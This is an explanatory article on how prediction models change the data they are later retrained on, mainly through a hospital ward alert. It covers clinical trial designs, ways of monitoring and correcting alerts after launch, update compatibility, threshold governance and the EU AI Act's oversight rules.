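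Farina and Perdomo prove that choosing at random among the models produced by any "no-regret" learning method is stable, meaning that no single model would have done better on the resulting data. A no-regret method is one whose average error eventually gets as low as that of the best fixed model in hindsight. They assume nothing about how people respond. Their result also covers several developers whose models affect the same people, such as competing navigation apps, and people who react to every past model and not just the latest. Earlier guarantees for several developers required their combined feedback to be weak, a condition that is harder to meet with each developer that joins.

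A stable mixture may still be a poor policy. In the school example, a prediction of 70% matches the average graduation rate but is wrong every year, because the actual rate is always 60% or 85%. The comparison with other models also uses only the data that the mixture produced, so it leaves out what would happen if the school helped every year, when 85% would graduate. Farina and Perdomo acknowledge that stability doesn't guarantee the lowest error. Stability also doesn't rule out harmful feedback, since a police force that sends every patrol to one district may never collect the data that would prove it wrong.

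Thresholds cause less trouble when scores are well spread out, because moving the cut-off slightly changes few decisions. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, show this for a lender. Their measure of feedback, L, is the effect of a loan on the chance of default multiplied by the density of applicants near the cut-off. If a loan changes that chance by 20 percentage points and scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, L is 0.2. L rises to 0.8 if applicants are four times as dense near the cut-off. Loan officers who re-enter an applicant's figures until the applicant passes could cause such a cluster.

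Mahrous and Di Pietro studied ranges that should contain the true outcome at least a set share of the time, such as 90%, once retraining has settled. The amount of data needed for a given reliability grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so an L of 0.2 requires about 1.6 times as much data as no feedback, 0.8 requires 25 times as much, and 0.9 requires 100 times as much. When L is 1 or more, no method can guarantee informative ranges in every case, though it may still succeed in some.

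### Change from outside

The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, treat the data as a mixture, in which one share responds to the model and the rest does not. The second share weakens the feedback. Suppose a video has s = 10 and b = 1.2, which would normally make predictions run away. If a quarter of its viewers arrive through links from friends and watch for 10 minutes whatever the platform predicts, then

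next prediction = 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (10 + 1.2 × current prediction) = 10 + 0.9 × current prediction

The predictions now settle at 100. But if those outside viewers, who make up a quarter of all viewers, start watching for 14 minutes instead of 10, the settling value rises to 110, and retraining needs many rounds to reach it.

Lee and Zrnic found both effects in a simulation based on the records of 30,000 credit-card customers. When the outside share of the data stayed the same from round to round, a larger share brought retraining closer to the stable model. When the share changed at random, a larger share made the results worse, because the stable model moved before retraining could reach it.

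### Slow reactions and changing operators

The basic theory assumes that people have finished reacting to one model before the developer trains the next. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that people's reactions may take hours for traffic but years for loans, because applicants only gradually learn how a lender decides. If a lender has to wait three years for each round of data, the 22 rounds in the earlier example would take 66 years. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution when the data must come from real use.

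Retraining before people have finished reacting changes the results, sometimes for the better. In the ward with b = −1.2, forecasts would alternate between 10 and 0 if staff adjusted fully before each retraining. If the model is retrained monthly and staff habits move only halfway to their new level each month, the forecasts are 10, 4, 4.6 and 4.54, settling almost at once. But a developer who estimated b from the changes of −6 and 0.6 would get −0.1 and think the feedback was weak. If the developer later switched to retraining once a year, after staff had fully adjusted, the swings would appear. With b = 1.2, slow reactions would slow the growth in the forecasts but not stop it.

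Operators also change how strong the feedback is, because b depends on how much weight they give the forecast. If staff grow to trust the ward forecast and prevent 1.1 falls for each one predicted instead of 0.8, the predictions will swing instead of settling, even though the software is the same. The value of s can change too, since staff who have stopped looking for risks themselves may let more patients fall when the forecast is low. Hardt shows that if b varies but always stays safely within the limits, the first model eventually stops affecting the predictions, although they may keep following a moving target.

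Hardt and Mendler-Dünner mention a model by Góis and colleagues in which people lose trust after inaccurate predictions, which changes how strongly they respond to the next ones. On the ward, staff might start to ignore forecasts that swing widely, so b would shrink and the forecasts would settle. Staff might then start to trust them again, in which case b would grow and the swings would return.

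## How to measure a system that alters its own data

Whether retraining settles depends on how strongly predictions affect outcomes, which a hospital can't measure from its ordinary records. They show how often flagged patients deteriorated, but not how often those patients would have deteriorated without the alert. To get a comparison, the hospital can withhold some alerts or try to estimate what would have happened without them.

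### The model, the operator and the two together

The hospital also has to decide what it is measuring, because three different quantities all get called accuracy or performance.

| Quantity | Question it answers | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | Do the scores match what happens to patients when nobody acts on them? | Run the model silently, without showing its scores |
| Operator's accuracy | How good is the doctor's judgement without the score? | Record her judgement before she sees it |
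| Joint outcome | Do patients do better when the doctor has the score? | Compare similar patients with and without it |

A good result on one measure of a system is weak evidence about its results on other measures. *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* tested an algorithm on eight general wards between 2007 and 2011. Its alerts were highly specific for later intensive care or death, according to the review *Predicting Patient Deterioration*, but sending them to the nurse manager did not improve outcomes. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* then sent alerts to the hospital's rapid response team, which attends emergencies on the wards. Of the patients whose alerts were sent to the team, 17.8% went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts stayed hidden.

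A trial in Kenya measured several links of the chain separately. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomised 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year medical diploma, to work with or without an assistant built on GPT-4o. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed only 20%, and the experts thought their response was justified in 28% of cases. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the assistant and 2.0% without it. Adjusted for officer and clinic, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the assistant's favour, but the interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes no effect. (The adjustment probably reverses the direction because the clinics were unbalanced. One of them supplied 1,088 assisted patients and only 401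 others.)

Courts have the further problem of selective labels, and randomisation gets around part of it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, studied 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides whether to require cash bail. The judge saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random half of cases. With invented numbers, the comparison works like this:

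| Out of 1,000 people arrested | Without advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, commit a crime | 100 | 90 |
| Released without bail, commit no crime | 600 | 590 |
| Cash bail required | 300 | 320 |

Nobody knows how many of the people in the last row would have committed no crime if released without bail. But the two groups are alike on average, so each should contain the same number of such people. If the judge releases ten fewer of them without bail when given the advice, ten more must have had to post it needlessly. The advice has therefore prevented ten errors of one kind and caused ten of the other, even though the total number of errors in each group is unknown.

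In the real cases, the judge agreed with the recommendation about 6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but made no fewer errors. The algorithm decided no case alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for its performance, but this was enough to show that it would have required needless bail more often than the judge did. These are interim results from a single county.

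### Withholding some alerts at random

The simplest comparison for the ward alert is to hide it for a random group of flagged patients. Suppose the model again flags 1,000 patients with a predicted risk of 40%, and the software withholds the alert for 200 of them.

| | Patients | Number who deteriorate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert withheld | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| Alert sent | 800 | 200 | 25% |
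| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 28% |

The outcomes of the 200 patients show that the model was calibrated, and the difference between the groups shows that alerts prevented 15 cases per 100 patients. An evaluator could not have learned either fact from the pooled rate of 28% alone.

Because the smaller group has only 200 patients, the estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval runs from about 33% to 47% for the 40% rate, and from about 8 to 22 per 100 for the number of cases prevented. The estimate of 15 cases prevented per 100 patients is the effect of sending an alert, not of treating a patient. If staff act on three-quarters of alerts, and alerts help only by prompting treatment, the treatment prevents 20 cases per 100 patients who receive it.

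*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) calls the patients without scores a hold-out set, intended mainly for retraining the model. A model fitted only to these patients would keep predicting their 40% risk under ordinary care, so successful alerts would not cause the retrained model to stop issuing them.

### Randomising whole wards

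A doctor who has worked with an alert for a year may spot the same signs in a patient whose alert the software has withheld. This helps the patient but makes the alert look less useful than it is. Cluster-randomised trials reduce the problem by assigning whole wards, hospitals or clinicians instead of individual patients. Agweyu and colleagues randomised officers for this reason, though officers at the same clinic could still talk to each other.

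*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reports a large trial of this kind. CONCERN is the early warning system that uses nurses' documentation. The researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units so that staff saw its scores in 37 and did not in the other 37. The analysis counted 181 deaths in 33,024 stays with the scores and 265 in 27,869 without them. After adjustment, the risk of death was 36% lower with the scores (interval 22% to 47%).

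Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by 25%, so a hospital that monitored only transfers would have thought CONCERN was doing harm. Counting deaths and transfers together, as eCARTv5's label does, would have shown a fall from 2.3% to 2.1%, a much smaller improvement than in deaths alone. The analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first recorded emergency, so it apparently left out patients who went to intensive care and died there. Some of the fall in deaths may therefore have come from patients being transferred before they died, rather than from lives saved.

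A cluster trial tests whether patients do better with the system as staff use it. It evaluates the model, the alert and the staff's response together, so a disappointing result doesn't show which of them to fix. If the software also calculates scores on the comparison wards without showing them to staff, the hospital can check the model's accuracy on patients whose care no alert has affected.

Comparison wards are hard to replace. In July 2026, 11 RWJBarnabas hospitals reported that mortality among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after they introduced Epic's deterioration alert, according to NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*. The alert may well have helped, but closer monitoring could also have lowered the rate by adding milder cases to the high-risk group. The before-and-after study of Epic's sepsis model has the same problem.

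These trials are slow, partly because patients on the same ward share staff and routines and so tend to have similar outcomes. Each extra patient from a ward adds less information than a patient from somewhere new:

effective number = patients / (1 + (patients per ward − 1) × correlation)

The CONCERN trial had about 820 stays per unit. If the correlation between stays in the same unit were only 0.01, the trial's 60,893 stays would provide as much information as about 6,600 independent ones. Rare outcomes make effects even harder to detect. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

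Follow-up and publication also take years, and by the time results appear, a hospital may be running a different version of the system. BMJ Group's *AI-guided stroke system cut new vascular events by 27%* (2026) describes a Chinese trial of decision support for stroke that admitted its first patients in January 2021 and published its results in March 2026. CONCERN's developers trained it on records from 2015 to 2019, and the journal article came out in April 2025 (Columbia University Irving Medical Center, *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*).

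*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) recommends adaptive platform trials, which can add a new version of the model as another group and drop an old one without restarting the trial. This saves setup time, but each version still needs enough patients.

### The objection to withholding alerts

In the example, the 200 patients without alerts had 80 cases of deterioration. With alerts they would have had about 50, so about 30 more people deteriorated, at least temporarily, because alerts were withheld for the measurement. A doctor who has a useful score ought to use it, and these patients never agreed to go without it. Chislett and colleagues add that randomised trials normally rest on equipoise, meaning real uncertainty among experts about which option is better. That uncertainty is gone once a score has proved useful.

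The main reply is that the alternatives also harm patients. If the hospital retrained the model on all 1,000 patients, the alerts would stop, as in the earlier example, and the next 1,000 patients would have 150 more cases. If it left the model alone, the model's accuracy would decay as patients and practice change. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) argues that refusing to let even one patient go without a score treats the harm to that patient as infinite, and means accepting a worse score for everyone else.

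Withholding a score also doesn't mean withholding care. In a study of deterioration alerts at Mount Sinai, the rapid response team still treated patients on wards without alerts if they met the standard criteria, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives*. This limits the harm from withholding alerts, but if the alerts work, some harm remains, because they are meant to catch patients whom the standard criteria miss or catch late.

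Asking for consent would respect patients' choices, but volunteers tend to differ from other patients, so a model retrained on their data may be wrong for everyone else. Hiding scores on whole wards gives neighbouring patients the same care, but a patient's care then depends on which ward has a free bed.

Chislett and colleagues conclude that whether a hold-out set is acceptable depends on the harm it could cause. They think one could be acceptable for SPARRA, the Scottish score, because an emergency admission within a year is not imminent and the score is a small part of what a family doctor considers. They call a hold-out set for Epic's sepsis alert a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent. They recognise the difficulty that a missing score tends to be most dangerous in the same settings where a wrong score is.

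By that standard, the ward alert looks closer to sepsis than to SPARRA. But the argument depends on hospitals knowing that the alert works, which can be uncertain at launch, as the two trials that found no benefit show. A stepped-wedge trial can test the alert during that period. Every hospital starts without the system and all eventually get it, in random order, so nobody loses an alert they already had. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for such a trial in South Korea. The benefit can also become uncertain again later. Fosset and colleagues point out that a model can stay accurate while its benefit disappears, for instance because staff no longer act on the alerts. A short hold-out period is then easier to defend than a permanent one.

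### Predicting the outcome under a stated treatment

Another approach, prediction under intervention, withholds nothing. It estimates what would happen to a patient under a particular treatment, whereas an ordinary model predicts what will happen under whatever care similar patients got. The doctor might see a 40% risk without extra treatment and 20% with it. If the estimates are right, retraining doesn't lower the 40% figure when more patients get treatment, because the model accounts for who was treated.

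Balcarcel and colleagues would ideally train such models on randomised trials. With ordinary records, the developer has to assume no unmeasured confounding, which means that the data include everything that affected both the choice of treatment and the outcome. Suppose treatment halves every patient's risk, but doctors mostly treat the patients who look unwell:

| | Treated patients who deteriorate | Untreated patients who deteriorate |
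|---|---|---|
| Look unwell | 120 of 400 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Look well | 10 of 100 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| All | 130 of 500 (26%) | 140 of 500 (28%) |

In the bottom row, treatment seems to have almost no effect. If the records show how each patient looked, the developer can instead average the two upper rows, since each contains half of the patients. This gives the correct risks, 20% with treatment and 40% without it. If the records don't show how patients looked, the developer has only the bottom row, and more data won't help. The method also fails if doctors treat every patient who looks unwell, because then there are no untreated patients in that group from whom to estimate the risk without treatment.

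The assumption that there are no unmeasured confounders is especially doubtful in decision support. The decision is left to a doctor because she knows things the software doesn't, and anything she acts on but doesn't record becomes an unmeasured confounder.

### Correcting a monitor for treatment

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, use the same kind of reasoning to monitor a model after launch. They first showed the size of the problem by altering the records behind a real deterioration model to simulate alerts that led to increasingly effective treatment. The model's apparent AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although its predictions had not changed.

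Their method first estimates how much the treatment changes patients' risk, then how many more patients receive it because of the alerts:

effect of alerts = (treatment effect × share treated) after launch − (treatment effect × share treated) before launch

corrected rate among flagged patients = observed rate − effect of alerts / share flagged

For example, a hospital has 10,000 patients, and the model flags 1,000 of them and sends every alert. Staff treat 750 of the flagged patients, none of whom would have been treated without the alerts, and the treatment lowers their risk by 20 percentage points. The treated patients are 7.5% of the total, so the effect of the alerts across the hospital is −20 × 0.075, or −1.5 points. Flagged patients are 10% of the total and deteriorate at an observed rate of 25%, so their corrected rate is 25 + 1.5/0.1, or 40%. This matches the rate from the hold-out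 set, but the calculation doesn't require one. The correction also changes the model's sensitivity. If 450 unflagged patients deteriorate, the model appears to have flagged 250 of 700 cases (36%), but if no alerts had been sent, it would have flagged 400 of 850 (47%).

Ansari and colleagues tested the method on a million simulated patients and 100 simulated clinicians, who varied in how much they used the alerts. They ran four scenarios, including one in which the treatment was introduced together with the model and one in which another new test was also increasing the treatment's use. When alerts raised the treatment rate by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% and the uncorrected rate among flagged patients by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values in all four scenarios, though they became erratic at high thresholds, where the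 model flags few patients.

The simulation never tested unmeasured confounding, an important difficulty in a real ward. It included facts that only the clinician could see, but in every scenario the clinicians gave those facts no weight in deciding whom to treat. If the hospital took its treatment effect from the bottom row of the table above, 2 points instead of 20, the corrected rate would be 26.5%, hardly better than no correction. Ansari and colleagues derive this bias and show that it grows with the number of extra treatments per alert. If the error in the treatment effect stayed the same, the bias would be close to zero for a full intensive care unit, where an alert can change who gets a bed but not how many people do.

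The method also requires that the outcome be yes-or-no, that each patient get a single prediction, and that the model influence staff only through alerts. A constantly updated score like eCARTv5's violates the second condition. The third is violated if staff can see low scores and become less vigilant. A hospital could check the method's result by withholding alerts at random for a few weeks.

### What a hospital has to record

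Each of these methods depends on data that hospitals often don't keep.

| Record | What the hospital can't do without it |
|---|---|
| The score, including scores too low for an alert | Check calibration or try another threshold |
| Whether the operator saw it, and whether the software withheld it at random | Separate a bad alert from an unread one |
| The operator's judgement before seeing it | Tell her accuracy from the joint result |
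| The action and its time | Estimate the effect of treatment |
| The model version | Know which model the results describe |
| The outcome | Measure any of the three quantities |

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for deterioration alerts and adds the clinicians' workload. The recorded model version has to cover thresholds and input definitions as well as the model, because changing them can alter what the doctor sees. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* therefore recommends a locked version for each release, with a record of the data and software behind it. The time of each input is also worth recording, since missing or late data can be an early sign of drift.

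Chislett and colleagues say most British health services lack the systems to log what doctors do in response to a score. Even a complete log would not show whether a doctor who gave antibiotics would have given them without the score.

A record of the clinician's judgement before she saw the model's score would help, but it is the record hospitals are least likely to have, because someone has to ask her for it. Asking before every alert would take time that a deteriorating patient may not have. The hospital could instead ask about a small random sample of patients at the start of a shift, including some the model rates as low risk. If it asked only about flagged patients, she would know from the question that the score was high.

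## Design choices and legal requirements

The designers of a decision support system choose what the operator sees, which records may train the next model, when the software changes and who may adjust it. Each choice affects how much the operator and the software depend on each other, so it helps to first identify where they do.

### Mapping the dependence

Matthew Johnson and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Coactive Design* (2014), which they wrote for teams of people and robots. They set three requirements for team members who rely on each other:

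- Observability: members can find out what the others are doing and what they know about the task.
- Predictability: members act regularly enough for the others to plan around them.
- Directability: members can influence what the others do, for example with an instruction, a warning or a correction.

The designer then fills in an interdependence table, which lists each task, who can do it, how reliably, and who could help. Wherever help is possible, the designer works out what the helper would need to see, expect or control. A short version for the ward alert might look like this:

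| Task | Who does it | Who can help | What the design has to provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count breaths | Nurse | Software, by spotting an old or unlikely figure | The age of each measurement (observability) |
| Estimate risk | Software, with some errors | Doctor, who has seen the patient | The inputs behind the score, and any that are missing (observability) |
| Decide on a transfer | Doctor | Software and nurse | The same alert threshold from one night to the next (predictability) |
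| Stop repeat alerts | Software | Doctor, who knows that treatment has begun | A way to mute alerts for a stated reason and time (directability) |

The table includes help that isn't strictly necessary. The software can estimate a risk without the doctor, but she can improve on the estimate if she sees that it relies on a breathing rate from six hours ago. The last row is easy to forget because the help goes from the doctor to the software. If she can't record that she has begun treating a patient, the alerts for that patient will continue.

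Johnson and colleagues used the method for a team that came first in the simulation round of a US military robotics contest in 2013. This is weak evidence for the method, since a strong team might have won without it. The contest also didn't test the method under clinical conditions, where a user may have 20 other patients to care for. The table is therefore more useful as a checklist, and following it doesn't guarantee a good design.

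### What the operator sees, and when

A doctor on a ward round has time to judge a patient before seeing the score, but a doctor answering an emergency call probably doesn't. Even when there is time, the evidence for having the doctor judge first is mixed, and doing so did not help in the heart-sound trial.

Gaube and colleagues showed doctors diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a person, although people had written all of it. The more expert doctors rated the advice lower when it was labelled as AI, but its quality affected their diagnoses whichever label it had. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a review for the French data protection authority, suggests that the doctors may have followed the advice because they had not yet formed a view, not because they deferred to a machine. Barot also cites evidence that people follow an algorithm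 more closely when they have very little time. Alerting doctors an hour earlier may therefore do more to help them judge independently than adding a box that asks for their opinion.

The designer also has to decide how to show uncertainty. Yunfeng Zhang, Vera Liao and Rachel Bellamy (2020) found that people who saw a model's confidence in each prediction were better at matching their trust to its accuracy, but their decisions did not become more accurate. Knowing that a model's confidence is low helps only if the operator has information that the model lacks.

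Confidence figures can also mislead. An eCARTv5 score of 93 corresponds to a rate of death or transfer of about 9 in 100, but it looks like near certainty. Showing the actual rate on screen would be less alarming and more accurate.

Explaining a model's advice to its users seems to help less than designers hope. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 clinicians to diagnose patients with sudden breathing failure. Without AI, 73% of their diagnoses were right. A good model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 if it came with an image showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced it. Deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over, lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without the images and 9.1 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Barot describes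 a similar result in psychiatry, where wrong treatment recommendations lowered clinicians' performance even though each came with a brief justification.

For the ward alert, a list of recent inputs would probably be more useful than an image or a paragraph of reasons, because the doctor can check it. If the list shows that the score rose after she ordered antibiotics, she knows the score partly reflects her own suspicion and can give it less weight.

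People sometimes make better decisions when a system withholds its advice. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues (2022) tested a wildlife conservation system that passed cases to people when its predictions were least reliable. People did better when they knew that the system had passed a case on but did not see its guess.

The absence of a ward alert is also ambiguous, because it can mean either a low risk score or no score at all. Imagine 1,000 patients without an alert. For 900 the score is low, and 2% of them deteriorate. For the other 100 the software could not calculate a score because measurements were missing, and 10% of them deteriorate. A doctor who assumes that every patient without an alert has a low score underestimates the second group's risk fivefold. The screen should therefore distinguish "low risk" from "no score".

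### What the model may learn from

A developer retraining the model can use judgements that doctors made before seeing its output, judgements they made afterwards, or neither. The choice matters most for patients the old model gets wrong.

In the earlier example, the doctor's labels corrected 80% of the model's errors when she judged first, but only 40% when she saw the model's answer first. If the model is always wrong about a certain kind of patient, a new model that learns the most common label will correct the error if trained on her independent labels, but repeat it if trained on her advised ones. Adding more advised labels only increases the new model's confidence in the wrong answer. If the two kinds are mixed, more than a quarter of the labels must be independent for the correct answer to be the most common.

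If a doctor sees the algorithm's score and overrides it, that is a good reason for someone else to review the case, even if the doctor's judgement is never used as a label.

A model that uses neither kind of judgement is trained on outcomes alone. This avoids copying opinions directly, but the outcomes may reflect treatment that the alert prompted. A deterioration model can only partly avoid using judgements, because one of its outcomes, transfer to intensive care, is itself a doctor's decision.

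To keep these sources apart, the hospital has to tag each data entry with its origin. A useful tag records who or what produced the entry, whether that person had seen a score, which model version produced the score, and which earlier entry the new one repeats. These tags will still miss some of the model's influence, because a doctor who has not seen today's score may remember yesterday's, or may have learned over a year to make judgments that resemble the model's scores.

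The last part of the tag matters most for language models that read notes. A nurse writes that a patient looks worse, the software repeats this in a summary, and the doctor quotes the summary in her note. The record now contains three reports of one observation. If that observation triples the odds of deterioration, it should raise a 20% risk to 43%, but a model that counts it three times will raise the risk to 87%.

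*Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether language models can learn to count repeated reports only once. It used invented yes-or-no questions, for example about the position of a valve. Each prompt gave a starting probability, the track record of each source, and a set of reports with links to any earlier reports they repeated, so the correct answer could be calculated.

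The researchers trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, in two ways. Ordinary training taught a model the correct probability for individual prompts. The new method also compared related prompts, and penalised a model for changing its answer when a report only repeated old evidence, or for changing it by the wrong amount when a report added new evidence.

They then gave the models eight reports in a row, each quoting the model's own previous answer. After ordinary training, the typical drift was enough to move a 50% estimate to about 73% or 75%. After the new training, the drift was only enough to move it to 52% or 53%. Errors in the response to new evidence also fell, by 41% in one model and 44% in the other.

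A model could avoid being swayed by repetition by ignoring every report, so Huang and colleagues compared pairs of reports that differed only in whether the prompt described them as a copy or a new measurement. The models distinguished copies from new measurements only 3% and 7% as much as they should have after ordinary training, and 78% and 77% as much after the new training.

In a final test, the models' answers affected what they read next. Each of three rounds added one report based on the model's answer and one to three repetitions by simulated people. There were more repetitions when the model was confident and the simulated people trusted it. The new training reduced drift and later errors by 65% to 91%.

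A formula generated the human relays in this test. The simulated people never doubted a report, misquoted it or added an observation of their own, so the result doesn't show what would happen on a ward. The links between reports were also always correct, whereas a hospital would have to create them, including for notes that staff copy by hand or information they pass on in conversation. The new method used 13 versions of each training example instead of 7, which may explain some of its advantage. The experiment does show that ordinary training is not enough to make these models use such links, even when the links are provided.

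### When the model changes

A fixed model gives staff time to learn how it behaves and gives evaluators one version to test. It also becomes outdated, as happened with Kopanitsa's deterioration system, whose predictions grew too extreme although nobody had changed it. A model that learns continuously can follow changes in patients and practice, but staff never know exactly which version they are using, and bad data can affect patients before anyone has reviewed it. Scheduled updates are a compromise because the model is outdated at most until the next release, and staff know in advance when it will change.

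Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019) that an update can make a model more accurate but the team that uses it less accurate, because people still rely on what they learned about where the old model fails. The paper defines an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right.

For example, an old model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients and wrong about the other 100, who are all on dialysis. The doctor has learned to ignore it for dialysis patients, and on her own she is right about 80 of them, so together they are right about 980 patients. One possible update is right about all the dialysis patients but wrong about all 60 patients with asthma. Another is right about 40 of the dialysis patients and makes no new errors.

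| | Model alone | With the doctor's old habits | Once she knows which patients it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| Update with new errors on asthma | 94% | 92% | 98.8% |
| Update with no new errors | 94% | 98% | 98.8% |

The updates are equally accurate, but the first has a compatibility of 93% and the second 100%. After the first update, the doctor rejects good advice about dialysis patients and accepts bad advice about those with asthma. The last column is calculated on the assumption that she can recognise the patients the new model gets wrong and is right about 80% of them herself.

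Bansal and colleagues found this pattern in a game in which people inspected products with an AI's help. They also retrained models on data about reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk, and found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. To fix this, they give extra weight in training to errors on cases the old model got right. This usually reduces accuracy somewhat, much as the penalty that dampens feedback does.

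The players in the game could learn the model's errors because they saw the results. Compatibility matters less for a doctor who rarely finds out whether an alert was right, because she may have no accurate picture of the model's errors for an update to disrupt. The remedy could also preserve the old model's errors. If the labels copied them, the developer will count them as right answers and penalise the new model for correcting them. Compatibility is therefore best measured on independent labels.

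Before release, the developer can run the new version silently on current patients to check its overall accuracy and see which patients it handles differently from the old version. The developer also needs to check the number of alerts, since the same threshold may produce 25 alerts a day with one version and 40 with the next. Releasing the update on a few wards first limits the harm from a mistake and allows a comparison with the other wards.

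Notices to staff should describe the change in terms they can use. Telling the doctor in the example that the system is "now reliable for dialysis patients, less reliable for asthma" would bring her from 92% to nearly 99%, while "more accurate than version 4" would not help her.

The hospital also needs to be able to return to the old model. To do so, it needs to keep that model together with its thresholds and input definitions, and decide in advance what would trigger the return. Going back restores the software within minutes, but it doesn't restore the staff's old habits. The records made under the failed version also remain in the database, and without tags, the developer can't keep them out of the next round of training.

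How much of this is worth doing depends on the system. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) proposes rating a model by how strongly its predictions influence the world and how serious the effects are, then choosing the level of algorithmic or human intervention to match. By that reasoning, a demand forecast for a bike station could reasonably update every night, while a hospital ward alert needs scheduled releases that someone has reviewed.

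### Who sets the threshold and who answers for it

Changing an alert's threshold can matter as much as changing the model. Suppose a lower threshold finds ten more deteriorating patients a month but adds 150 false alerts, each of which takes five minutes. The false alerts then take up twelve and a half hours of staff time a month. Ward staff need the developer to calculate this tradeoff, but only they know what they would otherwise do with the time.

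Letting doctors choose their own alert thresholds would respect their judgement, but the same alert would then mean different things to different people on a shift. A hospital committee that includes ward staff could reasonably set the threshold, with the developer supplying the figures. Doctors could still override any single alert.

Responsibility should go to people who have the power to act on it. In both hospitals and the military, people who fear blame for overriding a system have a reason to accept its bad advice, as Barot also warns. Blaming a doctor for everything is no better if she had 30 seconds to decide and could not see the system's inputs.

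In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA could itself count as an automated decision. According to Barot, a bank employee formally decided on each loan but always followed the score. The ruling limits how far an organisation can avoid the rules on automated decisions merely by adding a person to the process.

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends at least as much on relationships among people as on the relationship between a person and a screen. The essay draws on research by Pakarinen and Huising, who see expertise as something people produce by working together. A doctor who would once have asked a colleague about a puzzling patient may not bother if a score makes the answer look certain. Developers need regular contact with users because neither group knows enough alone. Banks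 adds that oversight also depends on the relationship between users and the people their decisions affect.

The case of the British visa tool supports this last point. A charity and its lawyers exposed the tool's feedback loop, although caseworkers had used it every day. In a hospital, the relational view would justify regular meetings where nurses, doctors and the developer review recent overrides, and a way for patients or relatives to question a decision.

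The essay doesn't test whether such relationships catch more errors, and colleagues can also share a mistake. If one doctor misses 40 of 100 wrong recommendations, an equally good second doctor who judges independently will miss only 16 of those 40. If the second doctor instead defers to the first doctor's approval, both will miss all 40. Conversation helps most when people bring different evidence.

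### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act has rules on human oversight and feedback loops, but as of December 2026 they do not yet apply to high-risk systems. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses that includes credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The 2028 date would normally apply to a ward alert.

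*Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers, the companies that supply high-risk systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it, to carry out.

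The article doesn't specify how anyone would test whether oversight works. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the duty concerning automation bias and question whether awareness of the bias is enough. The heart-sound trial suggests that it isn't, since knowing about the bias would not have told participants which recommendations were wrong. The article is more specific about remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. Separate confirmation is important for the same reason as with the two doctors.

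According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must remove or minimize the risk that biased outputs will affect the system's later inputs. They must also take suitable measures against any such feedback loops.

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) interprets this wording as covering only systems that update themselves continuously, which would exclude most of the feedback on a ward because it occurs with a fixed model. It is unclear whether a model that its developer retrains once a year "continues to learn". According to the paper, fixed models may still come under the article's general duty to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently, but the Act doesn't define "consistently". A successful alert looks less accurate the more patients it helps, so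 a provider that measured consistency from ordinary records could appear to be breaking the rule because its alert prevented deaths.

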